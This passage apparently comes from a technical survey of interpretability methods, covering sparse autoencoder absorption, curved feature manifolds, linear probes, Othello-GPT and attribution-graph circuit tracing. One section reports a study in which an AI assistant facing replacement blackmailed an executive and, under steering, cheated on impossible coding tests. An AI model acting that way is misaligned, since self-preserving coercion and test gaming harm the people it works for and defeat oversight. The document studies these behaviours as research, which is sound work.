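| Latent 2 | reads t, writes t | reads t, writes s + t |
| Activations on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | s + t | s + t |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature activations. Over 100 S-words, five of which are the word "short", the penalty is 105λ without absorption and 100λ with it. Chanin and colleagues prove more generally that absorbing a fraction δ of the parent feature lowers the expected penalty by δ times λ times the frequency of the child, so minimizing the penalty pushes training toward full absorption (δ = 1).

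The proof allows the written direction s + t to be longer than 1. SAE training usually fixes that length at 1, in which case latent 2 must fire at √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild "short". The total is then about 102λ, still less than 105λ.

The argument applies only when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". In an experiment with four artificial features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. Such pairs are common in language. Better optimisation won't prevent absorption, because the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss.

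The pressure to use few active latents can also merge independent features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six features. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square needs one active latent instead of two.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They developed separate tests for completeness and atomicity.

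"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete by SAE stitching, which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent is novel, meaning it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and adding the latent counts it twice. The paper trains eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and also uses two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

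Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel compared with the SAE half its size. One of them fired on "make sure" and had no close match in the smaller SAE. Adding the novel latents cut the smaller SAE's reconstruction error by almost 10%.

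The remaining latents mostly represented information the smaller SAE already captured, but more sparsely. The researchers swapped them in for their counterparts in the smaller SAE. By alternating additions and swaps, they could move gradually from the 768-latent SAE to one with 12,288. Some latents in a larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, which merging would predict but splitting alone would not.

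A meta-SAE tests whether an SAE's latents are atomic by training on the latents' directions instead of the model's activations. One meta-SAE reconstructed the 49,152 directions of a large SAE from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four for each. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on the model.

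Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a canonical set of latents, because small SAEs are incomplete and many latents in large ones are not atomic. They advise choosing the size by task, which fits their finding that no size gave the most accurate single-latent classifier on every dataset.

The evidence for incompleteness is strong, but the evidence about atomicity is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions and some of the pieces look accidental (the latent for the Android operating system included "Californian cities"). Even if a sum of pieces approximates a direction, the model may not build the concept from those pieces. Einstein's direction may overlap with Germany's simply because both make the same words more likely. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close match, so the results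 are far from arbitrary at a fixed size. They studied two small models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

### Nested dictionaries

If every size misses something, one option is to train several sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this within a single SAE. The first 2,048 latents must rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

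L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (A small auxiliary term is left out.) Instead of using a penalty, they keep only the strongest activations, so that a chosen average number of latents stays active.

The example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains latent 1 but not latent 2. With absorption, latent 1 does not activate on "short", so the squared error is the squared length of s + t, which is 2. Without absorption, latent 1 reconstructs s, which reduces the squared error to 1. The early latents therefore have to represent the general concept wherever it occurs, and later ones can add the details.

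On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAE with a standard one that selects active latents in the same way:

| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% longer |

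The Matryoshka SAE was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, and automated descriptions of its latents were about as accurate as those for other designs. On most measures it improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. For most purposes, a tenfold drop in absorption is worth a 2-point loss in explained variance.

First letters are a convenient test because everyone agrees on the hierarchy, but for most concepts nobody knows the right one. The researcher still chooses the nested sizes, which affects how general the early latents are. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same useful features reappear in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

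### Features that are curves

The discussion so far assumes that a feature is a single direction, along which a property can be weaker or stronger, but language models represent the days of the week as a loop. The months also form a loop, with January near February and December and far from June and July. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, published in May 2026, attributes the shape to the training text, in which neighbouring months appear in similar contexts.

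An idealised week would put day k at the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

in a two-dimensional plane within activation space. The day is then an angle, and "two days later" is the same rotation whatever the starting day. No single direction can do this job, because it flattens the loop onto a line and puts days from opposite sides next to each other. Researchers call such curved, low-dimensional shapes manifolds.

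Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that days, colours, temperatures and ages form curved shapes in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. Goodfire trained a small model to predict images of a car in a valley, and the car's position lay along a curve in activation space. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill, but steering in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images and sometimes made the car jump somewhere else.

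The most detailed case is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. This requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. The model represents the counts from 1 to 150 along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. A linear probe recovers the count almost perfectly, which on its own would suggest a single direction with larger counts further along. But a straight line would either have to be extremely long or put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart, and 150 separate dimensions would be wasteful.

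The curve also makes it simple to compare the current count with the line width. An attention head rotates the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the six-dimensional part of its activation with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line.

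### How one curve becomes many latents

Gurnee and colleagues first found the curve as ten separate dictionary features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. Usually two were active at a time. Together the ten reconstructed the curve well, but each alone looked like a detector for lines of a certain length.

The idealised week shows why features split. An SAE could cover the week's plane with four latents, pointing up, down, left and right. Most days would then need two active latents, with activations that add up to as much as 1.41. With seven latents, one for each day, every day needs a single latent with activation 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a separate latent for each day over latents shared across the week, just as it favours absorption. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, there is no obvious number of latents to stop at, and splitting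 could continue as long as the dictionary grows.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents acts as coordinates for the whole curve. In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the curve. Dilution is in between, with many partly overlapping latents. They trained five kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, on Llama 3.1 8B. On average they found dilution, and reconstructing a curve took far more latents than the curve had dimensions. When the curve represented calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others tracked the decade.

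Labels can be accurate for individual latents without describing the structure that the latents represent together. Goodfire found a surface that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE spread it over 23 latents. The automatic labels for these latents included words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history and the sides of triangles, but none mentioned rhyme.

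Latents that each capture part of a larger feature can be regrouped. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that fire together more or less often than their overall firing rates would predict. This recovered the surfaces for colour and temperature and revealed a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions failed. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping by firing patterns as a workaround, since latents with mixed roles blur the groups. TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* (2026) describes an alternative that Goodfire has since built, which breaks activations into multidimensional subspaces instead of single directions.

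Curves may also explain why dictionaries differ. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Gerasimov and colleagues that individual features can be unstable across independently trained SAEs while the subspaces they occupy reappear. One would expect this if there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into features.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that much of the field relied on a stronger assumption than it had evidence for. He accepts the weak claim that networks represent many things as directions. The strong feature hypothesis adds that they represent everything this way, and that each direction has one simple meaning. If that were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model, and someone could check the model for safety by going through the list.

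One of Smith's objections is that "simple" has no clear meaning, since "dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds. A bigger dictionary doesn't settle this, because in the limit it could have one latent for every example it had seen, which would explain nothing. He also points out that some variables matter only inside a computation. A counter in a program's loop has a clear function, but nobody would identify it from the texts that activate it.

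His deepest objection, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't explicitly represent. If the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another because it searched many possible continuations, there may be no internal state that represents the reason. Likewise, a model could behave as if it had a goal without having a "goal" feature.

Defenders have good answers to some of these objections. They can widen the definition of a feature to include curves and surfaces, which covers weekdays and character counts while keeping the idea of a catalogue. Bussmann and colleagues argue that absorption comes from the training objective and largely disappears with a better one. Gurnee and colleagues also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character-count curve in much the same way, so finer and finer splitting is not inevitable.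 They suspect that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the pattern. The result may not apply to loops such as the week, which have no such starting point. Defenders can also point out that AlphaZero's search runs outside the network, whereas anything one layer of a language model passes to a later one has to appear in the activations.

That last reply covers intermediate results but not the knowledge in the weights that produces them, and some intermediate results may still be hard to name. Smith's argument therefore holds against treating a catalogue of features as a guarantee, because a model might still be able to deceive even if the catalogue had no "deception" feature. The argument doesn't count against searching for particular features, which Smith himself says can be useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour.

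### Signs that the grain is wrong

If a latent doesn't fire on some clear cases of its concept, there is reason to suspect absorption, especially if those cases have nothing in common. A researcher can collect them and see which other latents fire there. If ablating one of those latents removes the concept's effect, it has probably absorbed the concept. A smaller or nested dictionary may then work better. Chanin and colleagues warn that their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the concept.

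Near-duplicates suggest that the dictionary is too fine, but they may differ in ways that matter. Gurnee and colleagues found three features for lines of about 20 to 45 characters. One was active for lines of any width, one responded more strongly to wide lines, and one responded more strongly to lines that were nearly full. A practical check is to train a classifier on one latent, add the second and see whether accuracy rises. Chanin and colleagues count a split when the classifier's F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, rises by more than 0.03. Comparing directions isn't enough to tell whether latents belong together, because latents on different parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions. Latents may also belong together even if they never fire at the same time.

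A label that fails on new data may be too narrow or too broad, or may describe only one range of a continuous quantity. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that automatic labels often missed the role that SAE features play in counting. Gurnee and colleagues had the same trouble at first, with dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They made progress by writing test texts in which only the line length changed and plotting each feature's activation against the character count. A row of overlapping humps in such a plot means that each feature responds to a different range of the same quantity, and the label should name that quantity.

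## Probing for a concept chosen in advance

To probe for a concept, such as "this request is harmful", a researcher collects examples with and without it and looks for a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. Because the examples are labelled in advance, the researcher knows what the direction is meant to capture, whereas the directions an SAE produces have to be named afterwards. However, the model may not use the concept the researcher chose.

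### Two ways to find the direction

Both common methods begin by running the model on labelled texts and saving the activation h at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over many. The simpler method subtracts one average from the other:

w = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it)

This is the difference-of-means direction. A linear probe instead learns w, together with an offset b, by trial and error:

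p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on the examples with the concept and close to 0 on the others. With either method, w · h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model towards the concept.

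The two directions can differ a lot. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the researcher had four texts:

| Text | Has the concept | Activation | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| B | yes | (4, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| C | no | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | no | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |

The means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This direction gives A and D the same score, even though they belong to different groups. A linear probe trained on these points learns a weight vector that is a multiple of (1, −1), which separates the groups perfectly. With w = (4, −4) and b = −4, for example, p is 0.98 for A and B and 0.02 for C and D. The second number has the same average in both groups, so by itself it carries no information about the concept. The probe uses it to cancel variation in the first number that the concept doesn't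 cause.

The direction (2, 0) is better for steering, although (1, −1) is the better detector. Adding (2, 0) to C gives exactly A, and adding it to D gives B. Adding (1, −1) to C gives (1, −1), which the probe scores as highly as A. But no text in the set has a negative second number, so the model may never have produced an activation like this one.

### What a successful probe shows

If a probe is accurate on new examples, the information is present at that layer and a simple function can extract it, but later layers may not use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Position*. A classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request shows that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.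 Changing the activations and measuring the refusal rate gives stronger evidence, though only for the kinds of prompt the researcher tried.

Even an excellent detector of a concept may pick up information that the model can do without. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Some SAE latents fired strongly for one particular name. Ablating such a latent lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities), compared with an average preference of 3.73. Yet the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts after fifteen of these latents were ablated at once. The most selective latents also tended to matter least. These results come from fifteen latents in one small model, so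 they can't establish a general rule.

### Probes that learn the answer themselves

Activations usually preserve much of the input, so a powerful enough probe (in the extreme case, another language model) can work out a concept that the network never computed. The probe's accuracy is then a result of its own computation rather than the network's.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, help show how much of a probe's accuracy could come from its own training rather than from the network. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. The network was not trained on these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them during its own training. Subtracting the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one gives its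 selectivity. Suppose a small probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 70% on the control, and a large one scores 97% and 93%. The small probe's selectivity is 27 points and the large one's is 4, so the large probe's result is much weaker evidence about the network.

Researchers prefer linear probes mainly because these can only compute a weighted sum of an activation's entries, so the network itself must do most of the computation needed to detect the concept. But a probe that is too simple can miss information that the network holds in another form. The same trade-off arises when researchers match a network to a whole algorithm, where a theorem shows that almost any match is possible if the mappings are unrestricted.

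Training a probe on random labels shows whether it can memorise, but not whether it can work out a rule for itself. To test for that, researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry some information about the input, so whatever accuracy the probe achieves comes from its own training.

### The colours in Othello-GPT

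The best-known case of a probe with the wrong concept comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares such as "C5", without any board or rules. The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained without any game that opens on C5, about a quarter of all possible games, predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

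The researchers then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, got the error down to 1.7%. They still got about 26% wrong on the untrained network, so the probes alone didn't account for the low error. The model seemed to have learned to represent the board, but in a nonlinear form.

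In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while nonlinear probes for colour peaked at 98.7%.

The first labels needed a nonlinear probe because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then m × t, with +1 for black. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, and over a whole game m alone gives almost no information about colour. The probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. If it found all of them and guessed the remaining colours, it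 would be right about 76% of the time. Nanda and colleagues measured 75% for linear colour probes.

Both teams also changed the model's activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them step by step until their nonlinear probe decoded a board with one square changed, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the new board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction at each layer. When they flipped a disc's colour, the predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 with no intervention. Some attention heads also attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which is consistent with the network computing "mine" and "yours".

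The board explains only part of how the model chooses moves. In the second half of the game, the model often settled on the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, perhaps because simpler rules suffice when few squares are empty. Changing the internal board still changed the moves in these positions, so several mechanisms may run side by side. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested larger language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and presents its evidence for an internal board as more direct than the earlier results.

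A linear probe may fail because the researcher picked the wrong concept, and a nonlinear probe may succeed by computing the researcher's concept from the one the model represents. Othello offered few alternative concepts to try, but for a concept such as honesty, nobody has a complete list of the similar distinctions a model might represent instead.

### From parts of speech to emotions

Early probes of language models mostly looked for properties of words, such as part of speech or which noun a pronoun refers to. Researchers now probe for judgements about whole situations. At Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wants to do harm. Keywords aren't enough to detect this. Their data included harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, and harmless requests that quoted harmful text, for instance by asking how many words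 it contained. They tested the probes on some jailbreaks and harmless disguises left out of training, and on different source datasets. A linear probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly, with a score above 0.999 out of 1.

In the most detailed recent study of this kind, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) chose 171 emotion words and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token on, took the mean for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across all emotions. This gave a difference-of-means direction for each emotion. To take out some of the irrelevant variation, they then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

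To check that these vectors responded to meaning rather than vocabulary, the researchers changed only a number in a prompt. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol instead of 1,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers.

They then tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. In one scenario the model plays a company's AI assistant, which learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. The researchers added or subtracted a vector with 5% of the typical length of an activation:

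| Vector | Blackmail when added | Blackmail when subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 72% | 0% |
| "Calm" | 0% | 66% |

Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, which one wouldn't expect if steering had merely damaged the model. In separate programming tasks with impossible tests, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. Even without steering, prompts that made the "desperate" vector more active led to more blackmail.

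Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the pattern isn't simply that bad feelings cause bad behaviour. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, since the final one recognised the test too often. The blackmail rate can also mislead, because with the strongest steering away from "calm", the model often emailed the whole company about the affair instead of using it for blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

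In the same study, researchers tested whether the model keeps a lasting record of a character's emotion, including one the character hides. They trained a linear classifier as a probe on generated dialogues covering 15 emotions, and it identified hidden emotions in held-out dialogues 76% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little to do with emotion. It had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The held-out dialogues came from the same source and had the same quirks, so testing on them could not reveal this.

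### How probes compare with SAE latents

If SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, a researcher looking for one of those concepts should do at least as well with an SAE latent as with a probe. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models with 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing SAE latents. The supervised methods received 144 examples per concept. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

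| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

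Linear probes were among the best detectors and among the worst at steering, as expected from the example with four texts. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection. Most of these concepts are evidently easy to detect from vocabulary, so the test can't show much about subtler ones. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE latent raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The gain in detection suggests that the SAE's original score was low because many latents had poor labels.

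Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabeled SAE latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the latent whose firing best predicted it. With the 50 best matches, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, though it stayed below prompting. This is only a partial rebuttal, because keeping the best matches selects concepts that the SAE happens to represent well, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled theirs. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier. Still, the result shows that poor labels had hidden much of what SAE latents can do.

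More demanding tests of detection have been unfavorable to SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding a method that uses SAE latents to five ordinary methods improved results on 113 classification tasks, from whether a name belongs to a basketball player to whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on new data. With plenty of examples, this procedure picked the SAE probe for 14 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also brought no overall benefit when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when many labels were wrong. When the test data differed in kind from the training data, they often did worse than ordinary probes.

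The last result is the most surprising, and Smith and colleagues found the same with harmful intent. They had expected a probe built from a few meaningful latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data. No single latent could fit even the training set. Around 20 latents could, but they transferred less well to new jailbreaks than the ordinary probe. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information, since a linear probe on its reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activation. "Harmful intent" may also not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents for it. The team gave SAE research lower priority because of this and similar findings elsewhere.

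### Concepts nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept, but SAEs have succeeded at tasks where the researcher is trying to find it, such as working out what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. The concept can be a familiar one, such as "surprise", as long as the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was relevant. A probe can't find such a concept, because training it requires labelled examples of something the researcher has already thought of.

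In an early version of the DeepMind project's data, for example, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to detect question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team cleaned the data, which presumably helped the ordinary probes too, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

Probes can also help with discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets without using an SAE. One way to do this is to run an ordinary probe over a large body of text and read the passages it scores highest. This works when the unexpected concept is mixed up with one the researcher was already probing for. The case for SAEs is stronger when there is no such starting point, but it also has less rigorous support, because it is hard to build a benchmark from a task with no known answer.

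The two methods work well together. Researchers can use an SAE, or a newer kind of probe that outputs sentences, to find a candidate concept. They can then collect labelled examples of it, train a linear probe to detect it, compute a difference of means for steering, and test both on texts from a different source.

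## Grouping features into a circuit people can follow

To explain how a network gets from a question to an answer, researchers have to find out which parts affect which others, not just which features are active on the prompt. The explanation must also have few enough parts for a person to follow. Early circuit studies of language models used whole attention heads as the parts. Newer ones start from hundreds or thousands of features and have to group them.

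### Naming a head by its role

The best-known early circuit concerns the sentences about Mary and John that Munigety later used. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Barez and colleagues count this among the studies that extended circuit analysis from image models to language models. The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to turn the attention of a third group, the "name movers", away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

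Calling head 9 in layer 9 a "name mover" describes what the head does rather than where it is. The label covers three heads with different weights and summarizes all those weights as one function, copying the name the head attends to. This raises the explanation's level of abstraction before anyone draws a diagram. It also makes the explanation easier to get wrong, because the label is based on one type of sentence and the same head may do something else in other text.

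Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, prefer smaller parts because a whole head or MLP plays many unrelated roles. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" can illustrate each stage.

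### Replacing the MLPs

An SAE can identify the features present before and after an MLP, but it doesn't show how the MLP turned one set into the other. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature works like a substitute neuron that is ideally easier to interpret.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. At layer 3, for example, the features' activations are

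a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

where x₃ is the residual stream and E₃ is a learned matrix. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The predicted MLP output at layer 3 adds up contributions from the features of all three layers so far:

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the real MLP output, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

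λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here dᵢ contains everything that feature i writes, and c and λ are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features and barely rises when a strong feature gets stronger. Including the length of dᵢ stops the transcoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening dᵢ.

The cross-layer design shortens circuits. Networks often amplify the same information in layer after layer. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in layer 1.

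The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. Its reconstructions have a normalised error of 21.7%. Researchers can run a model with such a transcoder in place of all its MLPs, and they call this version the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller research model with 18 layers, using prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement model gave the same top answer on 50% of them. That is respectable, because small errors in early layers affect all later layers, but it is too low for explaining individual answers.

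### From the replacement model to a graph

The researchers therefore adapt the replacement model to a single prompt. They run the original model on the Dallas prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each position attends to each earlier one. They freeze these patterns and the factors that rescale vectors between layers. They also record the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as a fixed correction called an error node.

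This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoder fails to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

Freezing has a mathematical benefit. The features' own thresholds are now the only nonlinear steps left, so the input to any feature is a plain sum of effects from earlier nodes. The effect of a source s on a target t is

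effect(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature. Its effect is 2. If the word "state" contributes 1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the Texas feature's total input is 3.5, and 57% of it comes from Dallas.

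A graph of all these effects can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the answer through all possible paths. They take absolute values and turn the effects on each node into shares that add up to 1. If S is the table of these shares, the total influence is

B = S + S² + S³ + …

where S covers direct effects, S² covers two-step paths, and so on. In the invented example, if Texas supplies 40% of the input to "Austin", Dallas has an influence of 0.57 × 0.4, or about 23%, through Texas. A direct shortcut worth 10% would raise this to 33%. The default setting keeps the top nodes that together have about 80% of the influence. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

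Pruning still leaves many features to read. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) made a graph for the Dallas prompt on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, and 1,182 features remained at their cutoff.

### Drawing the supernodes

The last step is to group related features by hand into "supernodes". In Haiku, several features active on the Dallas prompt relate to Texas, including one that responds mainly to Texas law and government. The legal side hardly matters for this question, so Lindsey and colleagues put that feature in the Texas group with the others. They also formed groups for "Dallas", "capital" and "state", and groups of output features, such as "say a capital" and "say Austin", that make particular words more likely.

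Grouping the features makes the main route easy to see. Dallas activates Texas, and "capital" activates "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin", which promotes the word "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin. The version people remember, "Dallas, Texas, Austin", leaves out the "capital" branch and the direct connection.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis by changing the groups' activations in Haiku itself. They fixed the groups and labels before measuring any effects. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but barely affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital" instead, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

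The best-known test is the swap of Texas for California that made Haiku answer "Sacramento". The graph for the Oakland prompt had a California group where the Dallas graph had a Texas group, so the researchers inhibited the Texas group and activated the California one. This is an informal relative of the interchange intervention, which copies the value of an intermediate variable from one run into another. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, we would not expect this change to produce the capital of California. Swapping in places that aren't U.S. states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

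### What grouping adds and what it hides

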